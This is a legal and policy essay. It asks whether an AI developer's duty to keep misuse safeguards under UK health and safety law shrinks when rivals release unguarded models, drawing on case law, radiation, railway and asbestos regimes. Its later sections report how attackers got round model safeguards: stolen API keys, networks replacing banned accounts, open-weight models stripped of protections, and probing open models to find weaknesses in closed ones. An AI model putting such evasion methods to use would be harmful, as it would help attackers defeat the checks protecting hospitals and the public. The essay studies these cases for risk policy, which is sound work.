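The headmaster in *Porter* won because the danger was slight. In the passage that *Regina v Porter* quotes, Lord Justice Moses listed other places at the school from which a child could jump: other flights of steps, a raised bed, a fire escape and many walls. He mentioned them because none had ever caused any trouble, which suggested that jumping at this school was not very dangerous. He did not argue that the steps were harmless because the child could have jumped from a wall instead, so his list would not help a developer who points out that the market is full of other models. Five models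 that can each help to shut down a hospital would be evidence of a serious danger.

A risk can also be both common and serious. Road traffic is as ordinary as playground steps, yet Veolia exposed its litter pickers to a material risk by putting them beside a dual carriageway. The New Law Journal's note on *Porter* says that the everyday nature of a risk is relevant to whether there was exposure, so it is one piece of evidence among others. A developer relying on that evidence would have to explain why a jury should infer from it that the developer's own model exposed nobody to a material risk.

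The reasoning in *Science Museum* supports the same conclusion. If several nearby buildings had also had contaminated cooling towers, passers-by would have been in danger anyway, but the museum's own plant would still have created a possibility of danger to them. The court would have been very unlikely to acquit the museum on the ground that legionella had become normal in that part of London.

The comparison is limited because blocked attackers may move elsewhere, while the bacteria in a cleaned cooling tower do not move to the next one. So although the museum example shows why a developer may be responsible for an exposure that others also create, it does not show how much benefit the law should credit to a safeguard when the harm can move elsewhere.

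*Porter* may help a developer in a more modest way. If a model repeats a warning from a school chemistry book, or a fact that anyone can find with a quick search, a jury might well decide that it exposes nobody to a real risk. The danger comes from ordinary knowledge that predates the models. This reasoning is close to comparing a model with the tools of a fixed past year, and it doesn't depend on what rivals have just released.

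### Harm that criminals do

Veolia's lorry driver was at worst careless, while most people who misuse AI models for attacks act deliberately. Prosecutors have also used the Act after deliberate violence, mainly to charge hospitals and care providers. In 2003, a psychiatric patient at Springfield University Hospital in London beat to death a healthcare assistant who was working alone. SHP's *NHS warned to prevent violence against staff* (2005) reports that the trust running the hospital pleaded guilty to failing to protect its employee and that the court fined it £28,000.

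That charge fell under section 2, which protects employees, but other cases have included charges under section 3. Kangs Solicitors describe an NHS trust that pleaded guilty under both sections and was fined £300,000 after attacks at a secure psychiatric unit nearly killed two nurses. HSE's inspector accepted that treating such patients involves an inherent risk of violence, but said the trust still had to keep staff and patients safe so far as was reasonably practicable. Blake Morgan's *Hefty health and safety at work fines following attacks on staff* describes prosecutions of two care companies, Parkcare and Priory, that also included section 3(1) charges.

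These cases show that a violent crime by a third party does not by itself take a risk outside the Act. They are weak authority for AI, because a guilty plea means the court does not have to rule on disputed law, and because the hospitals were caring for the attackers on their own premises and knew a good deal about them. An AI developer may know only a user's email address and requests.

The 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena is a closer comparison, because the attacker was a stranger to the businesses that ran the venue and its security. The public inquiry found serious failings in how they had assessed the threat. But according to the Institute of Licensing, it also concluded that there was no "specific duty to identify and mitigate the risk of terrorism", and that the voluntary system of police advice gave the public inadequate protection. Reeds Solicitors' *The Legal Implications of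 the 2021 Manchester Arena Attack Security Report* still treats section 3 as relevant to security lapses at events. Both can be right, since a general duty may cover terrorism in principle without specifying what a venue must do about it. The inquiry's finding suggests that a developer should not assume British law already has clear rules for attacks by strangers.

The House of Lords did rule on a stranger's deliberate act in a pollution case, *Empress Car*, which the judges discuss in *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (National Archives). A company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river, and an unknown person opened the tap. The Lords held that the company had still caused the pollution because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life, but that something as extraordinary as a terrorist attack could have broken the chain of causation.

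The fact that the danger was an everyday one counted against the company there, whereas it helped the defendant in *Porter*. If a court applied the same approach to AI, ransomware would be an ordinary crime that a developer must expect, while a biological attack might be extraordinary enough to excuse it. The developer would then, oddly, have a better defence for the worse harm. But the Lords were interpreting an offence of causing pollution, and section 3 does not require causation. A court that followed *Science Museum* would need to ask only whether the model created a real possibility of the attack.

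### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

If the prosecution proves that a business exposed people to a material risk, the business can defend itself by showing that it did everything reasonably practicable. *Chargot* is the leading case on who has to prove what. In that case, a dumper truck driver had died at work, and nobody had seen how. The defendants argued that the prosecution must identify exactly what they had done wrong.

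The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hope said that sections 2 and 3 describe a result the employer must achieve or prevent, and leave the means open. Once the prosecution proves that the employer did not achieve the result, section 40 requires the employer to prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a legal blog's note on the case, uses it as an example of a full legal burden, which requires the defendant to prove the point and not just raise a doubt about it.

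Lord Hope said that an injury at work will often be enough evidence of a breach, but that when nobody has been hurt the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and prove how the defendant failed in its duty. A general claim that frontier AI is dangerous would therefore not be enough. The prosecutor would have to identify, for example, a model's ability to help a novice grow a certain virus, and bring evidence that the developer had left this help open to the public.

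Section 40 matters a good deal to the argument about rivals, because even on the total-risk reading the developer would have to prove that most of the blocked harm moves elsewhere. In the hospital example, half the misuse goes through the developer's model, and its safeguard blocks 4.5 deaths a year. Suppose the court would regard the safeguard's cost as grossly disproportionate only if it averted less than one death a year. On the own-undertaking reading, the defence fails, because 4.5 is greater than one. On the total-risk reading, the developer has to prove that

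4.5 × (1 − s) < 1

and therefore that the switching rate s is above about 0.78. If its evidence shows only that the rate is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.95, it may well lose even on the reading that suits it.

The wording of section 40 gives some support to the narrower reading, though it does not settle the question. The defendant must prove that it could not reasonably have done more "to satisfy the duty", and the duty is to avoid exposing people to risk through its own undertaking. On this view, precautions are useful to the extent that they reduce that exposure. Lord Jauncey used similar language in the House of Lords in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, where he said that the likelihood of "the relevant risk" has to be weighed against the means, including the cost, needed to eliminate it. If the relevant risk is the one the defendant creates, a court would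 have no reason to subtract what happens on a rival's service.

The developer can reply by citing *Tangerine*, where Lord Justice Hughes said that what is reasonably practicable depends on all the circumstances of the case, mainly the foreseeable risk of injury, its gravity, and the implications of the suggested methods of avoiding it. If a filter sends attackers to an unguarded model, that is arguably one of its implications. The judge had machines and roads in mind, but his words are broad enough for a developer's lawyer to introduce evidence that attackers switch models, and a court would be unlikely to refuse to hear it.

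Rivals' conduct could also be evidence of normal practice. In *EGS*, the head of a large gate-equipment supplier accepted that installers commonly put the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The Court of Appeal thought this was no reason to stop the case, and doubted that the practice applied to gates with a gap a child could lean through. A developer whose competitors have no filters could make a similar point to a jury, but it would not prevent a trial.

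### HSE's withdrawn circular

The courts have largely left the calculation to HSE. Its most detailed rules on whose risk to count are in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (SPC/Permissioning/39). HID was the Hazardous Installations Directorate, the part of HSE that dealt with sites such as chemical works and offshore platforms. The circular told the directorate's inspectors how to judge whether an operator had reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

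HSE has withdrawn the circular. HSE's *Semi permanent circulars* lists it as held by the National Archives, where HSE generally sends circulars more than six years old, and lists no successor. The circular described its approach as the same as that of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, and HSE intends to keep the principles of that document's tolerability framework. The withdrawal therefore doesn't mean that HSE has rejected the circular's rules, but nobody can cite them as HSE's current instructions.

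The first rule concerns the source of the risk. The risk a business must address is the one that reasonably foreseeable hazardous events "from the duty holders' work activities" pose to its employees and others. This states the own-undertaking reading almost explicitly, and HSE still takes a similar position. Its current description of how it regulates defines a duty holder as the person or organisation that "creates the risk". Neither text mentions risks that several businesses create independently, so they are better evidence of HSE's starting point than of how it would respond to a developer that has a rival without safeguards.

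The circular also required inspectors to compare the costs and benefits of a measure relative to the baseline risk, and to evaluate every option for controlling a hazard against the same baseline. In the hospital example, this would stop a developer from assessing a cheap filter as though the developer had no rival, and an expensive one in a market with an unguarded rival. With those different baselines, the cheap filter would appear to avert nine deaths a year and the expensive one only 0.9, even if both blocked the same requests.

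The rule leaves open whether the one baseline should include the rival's model. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), the comparison of risk and sacrifice should start from "the current situation". This most naturally means the state of the operator's own plant, because the passage is about existing plants and whether to bring old equipment up to a newer standard. A developer might still argue that the ordinary meaning of the words covers an unguarded model that a rival has already released. But the same guidance favours controlling risk at source, which also supports the narrower reading.

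The circular is less favourable to the developer on relaxing a control measure, which it says "will be exceptional". It gives two examples: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. The circular is no longer current, but training slides by Bampton (2025), published by the British Occupational Hygiene Society, repeat the rule with the same two examples.

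A rival's release resembles neither example. The developer's model is as capable as before, and the hospitals have as many patients. Some attackers may leave the developer's service, but they are a source of the danger, not people exposed to it. The examples are illustrations, so a developer could propose a third kind of exception. It would have to explain why a change that leaves the public no safer should justify weaker controls.

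This rule applies only to a business that already has a control and wants to weaken it. The developer in the opening case has not yet released its model or installed its filter, so it could say that it has no control to relax. A company that had run a filter for a year and switched it off after a rival's release would find the rule harder to avoid. The presumption for the same safeguard could therefore differ depending on whether the rival released its model just before or just after the developer did.

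### Users who leave for a rival

The circular's fourth rule comes closest to the switching problem. It covers safety measures that protect one group of people by endangering another. In the circular's example, a site that stores a hazardous substance in bulk moves to drums. Less of the substance can then escape at once, which makes the neighbours safer, but workers face a new risk when they change the drums over. The operator must subtract the added risk to the workers from the benefit to the neighbours, but "only to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control".

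Applied to AI, the rule seems to favour the own-undertaking reading. Of the 4.5 deaths a year that the safeguard blocks, attackers go on to cause 3.6 with other models. If c is the proportion of this moved harm over which the developer has control, the benefit of the safeguard is

Hqb(1 − cs)

where Hqb is the harm blocked, as before. A developer has no control over a rival's model, so if all the harm moves there, c is zero and the safeguard gets credit for the full 4.5 deaths. If a quarter of the moved harm goes to an older, unguarded model that the developer itself still offers, c is 0.25. The developer then has to subtract 0.9 deaths, which leaves 3.6. To get the full credit, it would have to guard the older model as well.

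That inference goes beyond what HSE wrote. The rule is about a transfer of risk "to other people", and in the drum example the neighbours become safer while the workers bear the new risk. When an attacker switches models, the same hospital patients are in danger before and after. A developer could argue that its filter has transferred no risk and has only failed to protect the people it was for. The circular counts a measure's benefits in "fatalities, etc. avoided", and the filter avoids no fatality if the patient dies through a rival's model instead.

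It is also unclear what counts as control. A developer cannot make a rival install a filter, but it has some influence over whether blocked users switch to that rival. It could report a suspected attacker to the police instead of only closing the account. If control over the decision to switch counted, c would be more than zero even when all the moved harm involved rivals' models. The drums were on a single site, so HSE did not need to distinguish control over where the danger goes from control over the place where it ends up.

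The case in which the switching rate exceeds 1 shows why a court might hesitate to apply the rule literally. Setting c at zero would still credit the safeguard with averting 4.5 deaths a year, so the developer might have to install it even though it would increase total deaths. HSE can't have had this result in mind when it limited an operator's calculation to what the operator controls. The rule is reasonable evidence that HSE did not expect a business to account for risks on premises it could not manage, but much weaker evidence that a court would ignore proof that a particular safeguard made the public less safe.

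## How other safety regimes treat one source among many

If a business is responsible only for the risks it controls, somebody else has to track the combined risk from many businesses. Radiation and chemical-site regulators, railways, and courts that hear asbestos claims have worked on this problem for decades. Radiation protection has the most complete answer, because it restricts both each source and the total.

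### Radiation: a constraint on each source and a limit on the total

Someone who lives near a nuclear site may receive radiation from its discharges, from a second site along the coast, and from waste that a long-closed factory left in the sea. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a charity whose advice underlies most national radiation rules, described its current system in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103).

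ICRP measures exposure in sieverts and estimates the risk of harm from low doses, mostly cancer, at about 5% per sievert. A dose of one thousandth of a sievert (1 mSv) carries a risk of roughly 1 in 20,000. ICRP assumes that each extra unit of dose adds the same risk however much the person has already received, as long as doses stay well below those that damage tissue directly. This assumption lets a regulator deal with one source at a time.

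The dose constraint is an upper bound on the yearly dose that planners may expect members of the public to receive from a single source. The operator discards any design that would exceed it, then reduces the dose further until it is "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account. This second step resembles ALARP. ICRP warns that an operator who treats the constraint as a target has not done enough.

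The dose limit caps the total radiation dose a person receives from all regulated sources in planned operation, excluding medical treatment and natural background radiation.

The figures for England come from the Environment Agency's *Radiological protection of people and the environment* (2024). *Independent dose assessment of General Nuclear System's UK HPR1000* gives the stricter constraint that regulators apply to new nuclear power stations. The UK HPR1000 is a reactor design proposed for Britain.

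| Restriction on public exposure | What it covers | Dose per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dose limit | All regulated sources together | 1 mSv |
| Constraint | Discharges from any single site | 0.5 mSv |
| Constraint | Any new source | 0.3 mSv |
| Constraint | New nuclear power stations | 0.15 mSv |

Constraints alone would not guarantee that everyone stays below the limit, because four new sources at 0.3 mSv each could give the same person 1.2 mSv. ICRP recognises this, but presumes that one source will usually dominate a person's exposure. It also objects to operators artificially dividing a source to avoid protective action. The English constraint of 0.5 mSv on whole sites makes that harder, because two new sources on one site at 0.3 mSv each would meet their own constraints but together exceed the site's.

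On the Cumbrian coast in north-west England, people are exposed to radiation from a large source and a small one. According to *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024*, the regulators' annual survey, the most exposed person there ate a lot of shellfish and received a dose of 0.20 mSv in 2024. About 0.18 mSv came from the past discharges of a closed phosphate factory at Whitehaven, and only 0.018 mSv came from the Sellafield nuclear site and a nearby waste repository.

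Sellafield's operator has to keep the doses from its own site as low as reasonably achievable, even though it could argue, as the AI developer does, that its own contribution hardly matters. Removing that contribution entirely, along with the repository's, would have lowered this person's dose by only 9%. Natural radiation is by far the largest part of public exposure, but ICRP likewise sees "no justification for reducing the attention paid to smaller" sources that people can control more easily.

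A dangerous neighbour can tighten the restrictions on an operator. If other regulated sources already gave someone 0.9 mSv, a new source that added 0.2 mSv would meet its own constraint but take the person over the limit, so the Environment Agency's rules would forbid it. The AI developer instead wants its obligations to shrink when a rival is dangerous.

Figures for one source and for the total can also describe different people. Sellafield Ltd's *Annual Review of Environmental Performance 2025/26* (2026) estimates that the site gave the person it exposed most 0.049 mSv in 2024, mostly from time spent on contaminated beaches. That is nearly three times the regulators' figure of 0.018 mSv, which is for the shellfish eater, the person with the highest dose from all sources combined. Looking only at the person with the highest total would therefore underestimate the most that Sellafield exposed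 anyone to.

### Who adds up the doses

Regulators add up the doses from different sources, and they do some of this before a site opens. The *Sizewell C Independent Dose Assessment Report* put the dose from Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, at 0.0047 mSv a year for the most exposed group. Including the two older stations next door and past discharges raised the figure to 0.028 mSv. Once sites are operating, public bodies measure radioactivity in food and the environment independently of the operators and use the results to check the operators' monitoring (Environment Agency, *Radioactivity in food and the environment (RIFE) report*, 2018).

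The total is difficult to calculate even with a common unit. ICRP admits that it is rarely possible to assess a person's total dose from all sources, especially for a member of the public. Germany faced this problem when a 2013 European directive required it to apply the 1 mSv limit to the sum of all authorised activities. Until then it had used separate limits, including 0.3 mSv a year each for discharges in air and in water.

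The German environment ministry pointed out that existing dose estimates used very different methods and varying degrees of caution. The estimates were good enough to show that each activity complied, because an overestimate did no harm. But adding several overestimates could give a total dose that nobody received. The German Commission on Radiological Protection's *Implementation of the dose limit for members of the public* (2015) recommended that officials declare the limit exceeded only on the basis of realistic, case-specific estimates. It also proposed leaving out the transport of radioactive materials, following earlier studies and a cut-off for small doses.

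AI developers' risk estimates would raise the same difficulty. If one developer assumes that every suspicious user is a capable attacker and another counts only confirmed attacks, adding their figures would not give a meaningful total.

### Canvey Island and the planner's duty

Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, already had oil and gas installations when United Refineries got permission in 1973 to build a refinery there. Residents objected to the accumulation of hazards. The local MP told Parliament (Hansard, 1978) that a 1975 planning inquiry had recommended revoking the permission and had asked for an expert study of the "totality of risks" to local people from existing and proposed sites.

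Safety specialists from the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority carried out the study for HSE. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering handbook, describes it as Britain's most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations. HSE published the results in June 1978. Even after adding up the dangers, it concluded that there were no health and safety reasons to close the existing installations or to refuse three outstanding refinery proposals, provided the companies made certain improvements. The MP complained that the study had given the government an excuse not to revoke the permission.

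The government split the follow-up in two. Albert Booth, the employment secretary, said in Hansard that HSE was discussing the existing activities with the companies, while the environment secretary and local planning authorities would consider the proposed developments. In a second report in 1981, HSE covered changes since the first and estimated that the risks were considerably lower.

HSE had studied the area as a whole, but it enforced the law one site at a time. Between June 1978 and October 1981, it served three enforcement notices, all on the same high-risk installation, and began one prosecution (Hansard, 1981). The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) still apply site by site. In *Major industrial accidents*, Castle Point Borough Council lists two sites on Canvey Island in the stricter of the two COMAH categories. Each operator must show in a safety report that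 it has taken all necessary measures to minimise the risks from its own site.

Planners can keep people away from a hazard, a power that operators lack. HSE advises planning authorities on proposed buildings near major hazard sites. For large petroleum depots, research funded by HSE recommended a zone extending 150 metres, inside which HSE would advise against all normally occupied buildings. An operator can make its tanks less likely to explode, but it can't usually stop someone else from building a housing estate next to them, and it can't refuse a rival permission to build more tanks.

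Canvey's installations could also endanger each other, for example if an explosion at one site set off a fire at the next. Engineers call this a domino effect. COMAH requires the authorities to identify groups of sites whose closeness makes a major accident more likely or more serious. Each operator in such a group is still responsible for its own site, but it must exchange information with the others and take account of the overall hazard in its safety report and emergency plans.

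The AI equivalent would be two models that together help an attacker more than either does alone. A version of the domino rules might require their developers to share information about suspicious users or about how one model's answers fill gaps in the other's. Someone outside the companies would have to decide which models belonged in a group.

### Rail passengers who switch to cars

Railways have a problem closer to the AI developer's than nuclear sites do, because a safety measure can push people towards something more dangerous. Fitting a filter at one nuclear site doesn't make another discharge more, but if trains become slower or more expensive, some passengers drive instead, which is much more dangerous per kilometre. This happened after a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in 2000, killing four people. The track's owner imposed speed restrictions across the network, and many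 passengers switched to driving.

Suppose a new warning system would avert two rail deaths a year, and the fare rise that pays for it would shift 100 million passenger-kilometres a year to cars. If driving kills two more people per billion passenger-kilometres than rail does, the shift adds 0.2 deaths a year and the net saving is 1.8 lives. A system that cost ten times as much and shifted ten times as much travel would add two deaths a year, cancelling its benefit. These figures are invented, but in practice the added road risk is small compared with the benefit for most sensible rail safety measures, and can be about as large as the benefit for very expensive ones funded by passengers.

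British rail companies owe the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which are the basis of *Taking Safe Decisions*, the guidance from the industry's safety body, RSSB. The Act doesn't mention passengers who switch from rail to road. Section 3 concerns risks to which a company exposes people through its own undertaking, so the more natural reading is that an operator need not subtract these passengers' road deaths from the benefit of a rail safety measure. A former passenger who dies in a car crash was exposed to that risk by driving, which is not part of the rail company's undertaking.

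This is an inference from the wording of the duty, and an operator could contest it. Setting fares is part of running a railway, so a fare rise that predictably puts people on dangerous roads is arguably part of how the company conducts its undertaking. That argument would be stronger for a measure that clearly caused more deaths than it prevented.

Government finds it easier to consider total societal risk. When the Department for Transport appraises rail spending, it includes the road accidents avoided by people who give up driving. In a thesis on transport safety, Patel goes further and investigates encouraging travellers to use safer modes as a safety policy in itself. Patel argues that policymakers have overlooked potentially important and cheap improvements of this kind. Only a body responsible for both roads and railways could pursue such a policy.

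A rail safety measure makes passengers switch to other transport by adding expense or delay, so a measure that adds little of either drives away hardly anyone. But a misuse filter sends attackers elsewhere by blocking them, and it may do so even if it adds little expense or delay. The developer therefore can't assume that switching will be as small a problem for its filter as it is for most rail safety measures.

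### GAMAB: at least as safe as what exists

Some European railways have used a test called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in use. The principle comes from France, and the European railway standard EN 50126 has presented it alongside ALARP as one way to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

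GAMAB and ALARP can give different results. Suppose an old signalling system causes two deaths a year, its replacement would also cause two, and a cheap additional device would prevent one of those deaths each year. The replacement passes GAMAB without the device, but ALARP would require the operator to fit it because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to saving a life every year.

GAMAB requires new railway equipment to be at least as safe as existing equipment, which it normally replaces. If the old and new equipment each cause two deaths a year, the total stays at two. A new AI model usually joins its rivals on the market instead. GAMAB looks attractive to a developer whose rival has released an unguarded model, because the developer's own unguarded model would pass by being no worse. But if each model causes two deaths that would not otherwise have happened, the total doubles.

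GAMAB sets only a minimum, even where the second release adds little risk because blocked attackers would simply use the rival's model. It doesn't require a developer to ask whether it could cheaply do better than the worst comparable product. The outcome also depends mostly on which rival is used for comparison, since the test would be much harder if the developer had to match the one with the best safeguards.

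### Asbestos: several employers and one disease

The courts have dealt with several sources of the same danger after the harm has happened. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that often appears decades after exposure. Many victims had worked with asbestos for more than one employer, and medical science could not establish whose fibres had caused the disease. Under the but-for test, each employer could blame the others, and the victim could not prove a case against any of them.

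In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords made an exception to the usual rule on causation. It held that an employer who had wrongly exposed a worker to asbestos was liable if the exposure had materially increased the worker's risk of mesothelioma, even though other employers had also increased it. The Lords accepted that an employer might have to pay for a cancer it had not caused, but considered this less unjust than leaving the victim with nothing.

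In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords held that an employer was liable only for a share of the damages that reflected its contribution to the risk. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers and later while self-employed. The ruling was a serious problem for victims because many of the companies responsible had gone out of business. If a court assessed the damages at £100,000 and the only surviving employer had contributed a fifth of the risk, the victim would receive £20,000.

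Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, the victim can recover the full £100,000 from any one responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. A court can still reduce the damages if the victim was partly at fault. Under both *Barker* and the Act, an employer remained liable even if someone else had exposed the worker to the same danger, but they differed on who bore the loss when other employers could not pay.

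*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) later tested how small a contribution could be. Apart from exposure at work, a woman's only known exposure to asbestos was the low level in the general environment. The trial judge found that her employer's asbestos had raised her risk by 18%. The employer argued that she would probably have developed the disease anyway, which was likely on those figures. The Supreme Court still held the employer liable because an 18% increase was material.

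These cases concern compensation, so they support the own-undertaking reading less than they appear to. The employers had already breached their duties, and the courts had to decide who should pay for the resulting disease, not how much an employer should have spent on ventilation or masks. An ALARP judgment is about that spending and is made before the harm, so it needs an estimate of what each precaution would achieve.

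The reason for the *Fairchild* exception is also weaker before anyone is hurt. The Lords relaxed the rules of proof so that a person with a fatal disease would not lose a claim because of a gap in medical knowledge. When a developer is considering a filter, nobody needs compensation yet, and the developer's estimate can include the uncertainty about which model an attacker will use.

As with legionella in a cooling tower, controlling asbestos at one business does not move it to another. If one of a worker's three employers had provided proper masks, the worker's total risk would have fallen, so the courts in *Fairchild* and the later cases did not have to consider whether one business's precautions would shift risk to another.

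### What carries over to AI developers

Radiation protection and COMAH both require each operator to control its own source, and neither relaxes that duty because a neighbour is more dangerous. This supports the own-undertaking reading as a rule for individual developers. But both regimes also have public authorities that consider several sources together and can refuse permission for another.

Frontier AI has no such authority. No national or international body has set a limit on the total risk that people may bear from all developers' models, so regulators have no limit to divide into constraints for each developer. Frontier AI also lacks a common unit of risk comparable to the sievert and an independent annual survey of the combined harm. A developer's safety team that tried to estimate the total would be doing a job that radiation law gives to regulators, with little information about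 its rivals' users.

A system of constraints could, however, handle attackers switching between models if it covered every developer. Suppose a regulator wanted to keep hospital deaths from AI-assisted ransomware below two a year, and allowed each of five developers no more than 0.3 a year through its own model, for a total of at most 1.5. If one developer's filter drove attackers to a second developer's model, deaths through the second model would rise, and its developer would have to improve its safeguards to stay within its limit. The regulator could enforce the total without knowing the switching rate.

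The system would fail if attackers could move to a model that the regulator could not control, such as one that anybody can download and run privately. If blocked attackers caused four deaths a year with that model, all five developers could meet their constraints while the total reached 5.5. Radiation regulators cannot control natural background radiation either, and they leave it out of the dose limit. This is safe because shielding a power station doesn't make the rocks underneath it more radioactive. An AI regulator that left out the uncontrolled model would be ignoring deaths caused by attackers whom the other developers' safeguards had diverted to it.

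## What a rival's release does to each kind of AI risk

The effect of a rival's release depends on the kind of risk. A safeguard shifts harm from one model to another only when someone wants to do the harm and can try another model, as ransomware gangs do. No such shift occurs when someone trusts a chatbot's bad medical advice, or when a company's own model breaks out of a test.

| Kind of risk | Effect of a rival's release on own-undertaking risk | Effect on the net risk reduction from the developer's safeguard |
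| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Lowers it only if attackers move to the rival of their own accord | Lowers it if blocked attackers succeed with the rival's model |
| Accidents among users | Lowers it only if users move to the rival | Lowers it in about the same proportion |
| Loss of control and harm from testing | None | Little or none |
| Theft of weights | Lowers it if anyone can download the rival's model and it is as capable | Lowers it for the same reason |

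### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which a developer could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without adding to the total risk of misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, and they don't present the list as complete.

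If attackers don't know of the rival's model or can't easily use it, the switching rate stays below 1 and the safeguard prevents some harm. The condition about combined use matters even when every blocked attacker switches successfully, because dropping the safeguard lets those attackers use both models together.

Attackers may choose a model because it is famous, unaware that a less familiar one would help them more. If the famous model then loses its safeguards, more of them succeed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used other people's access keys to run Claude, the company's own model. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on keys that other customers had left exposed. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters switched their attacks to keys they found inside victims'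 systems. All of them could have downloaded an open-weight model instead, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can copy and run. These cases show that attackers don't always use an available alternative. The attackers may have known of other models and still preferred a stolen key, which, as Anthropic points out, lets them work at the owner's expense and under the owner's name.

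Some blocked users return to the same model. In a post about companies that copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, Anthropic describes reseller networks that replace each banned account with a new one. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. In the hospital example, if a third of the blocked harm came back through new accounts, the share that the safeguard blocks would fall from 90% to 60%. The developer would have to use the lower figure on either reading of ALARP, whether or not a rival had released a model.

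Attackers may also settle for a less guarded model from the same company. In its cyber cases, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but not of Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against harmful cyber work. Either those safeguards turned attackers away or Anthropic missed the ones who got through.

### How easily attackers can switch

An attacker who switches from a guarded model to an open-weight one usually gets a less advanced model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag between the best open-weight and closed models at less than a year and noted that it had shortened. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate of six months to a year. The lag matters little to a criminal who wants a convincing phishing email, since last year's models write those well, but it matters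 much more for tasks that only the newest models can manage. It also varies by skill. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best available at searching and browsing the web as an agent when it was released in January 2026.

Open models can come close to the best closed models on a dangerous skill. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two open models from other companies, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities to those already available. A developer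 could cite the scores as evidence that an attacker loses little by switching models, but a real project involves many tasks that the test leaves out, and models with similar scores may differ on those.

Some people who can download a capable model still can't run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Gizmodo, reporting on research by Google's threat intelligence team, describes a hacking group, UNC6508, that was still studying how to set up open models on its own machines. A lone criminal blocked by a filter may therefore give up, while a state agency may switch to running an open model.

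Attackers need less skill to get around safeguards, because they can download a model from which someone else has already removed them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models modified specifically to disable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is one of the few sources that describe what a particular user did after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, but hardly anyone had seen them. No video in the campaign had more than four views by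 late November, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108.

The refusal prevented no campaigns, so the switching rate measured in campaigns was 1. The rate measured in harm is unknown, because a plan from ChatGPT might have worked better than the one the operators used. OpenAI doesn't know whether another model helped them to plan, although the user claimed that teams in the same province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. OpenAI also found that the spread of such material depended more on the popularity of the accounts posting it than on the use of AI, so refusing to write a plan may avert little harm even when no rival is available.

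We can't estimate a switching rate for ransomware or biological weapons from this case. A company normally can't see what people do after they leave its service, but this user happened to come back and describe what happened next. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable and novel cases for its report, so the report can't show what a typical blocked attacker does.

### Attackers who use several models

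By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding malicious users who appeared to rely on more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for a separate video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that users writing in Chinese turned to ChatGPT for help improving automated phishing that they hoped to run with DeepSeek.

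These cases show that attackers combine models, but not that the combination did more harm than a single model would have, or that the attackers needed ChatGPT in particular. Another chatbot could probably have written the prompts for the video model. To rebut a developer's claim that its safeguard no longer matters, a critic would have to show that the developer's model gives attackers something they couldn't get from the models they already have.

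The hacktivist case in Anthropic's report is somewhat better evidence. Part of the attacker's system checked findings from different AI models against each other. That takes more than one model, but two rivals' models might have been enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one, where the provider's monitoring makes them harder to discover directly. A rival's open release could therefore weaken the developer's safeguards and raise its own-undertaking risk. The sensible response would be to strengthen those safeguards, although developers usually want to treat a rival's release as a reason to relax them.

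### When a head start protects defenders

Some cyber safeguards work by delaying attackers. A developer can give a new model to software companies first, so they can fix flaws before criminals get the same help in finding them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to estimate how long this head start should last.

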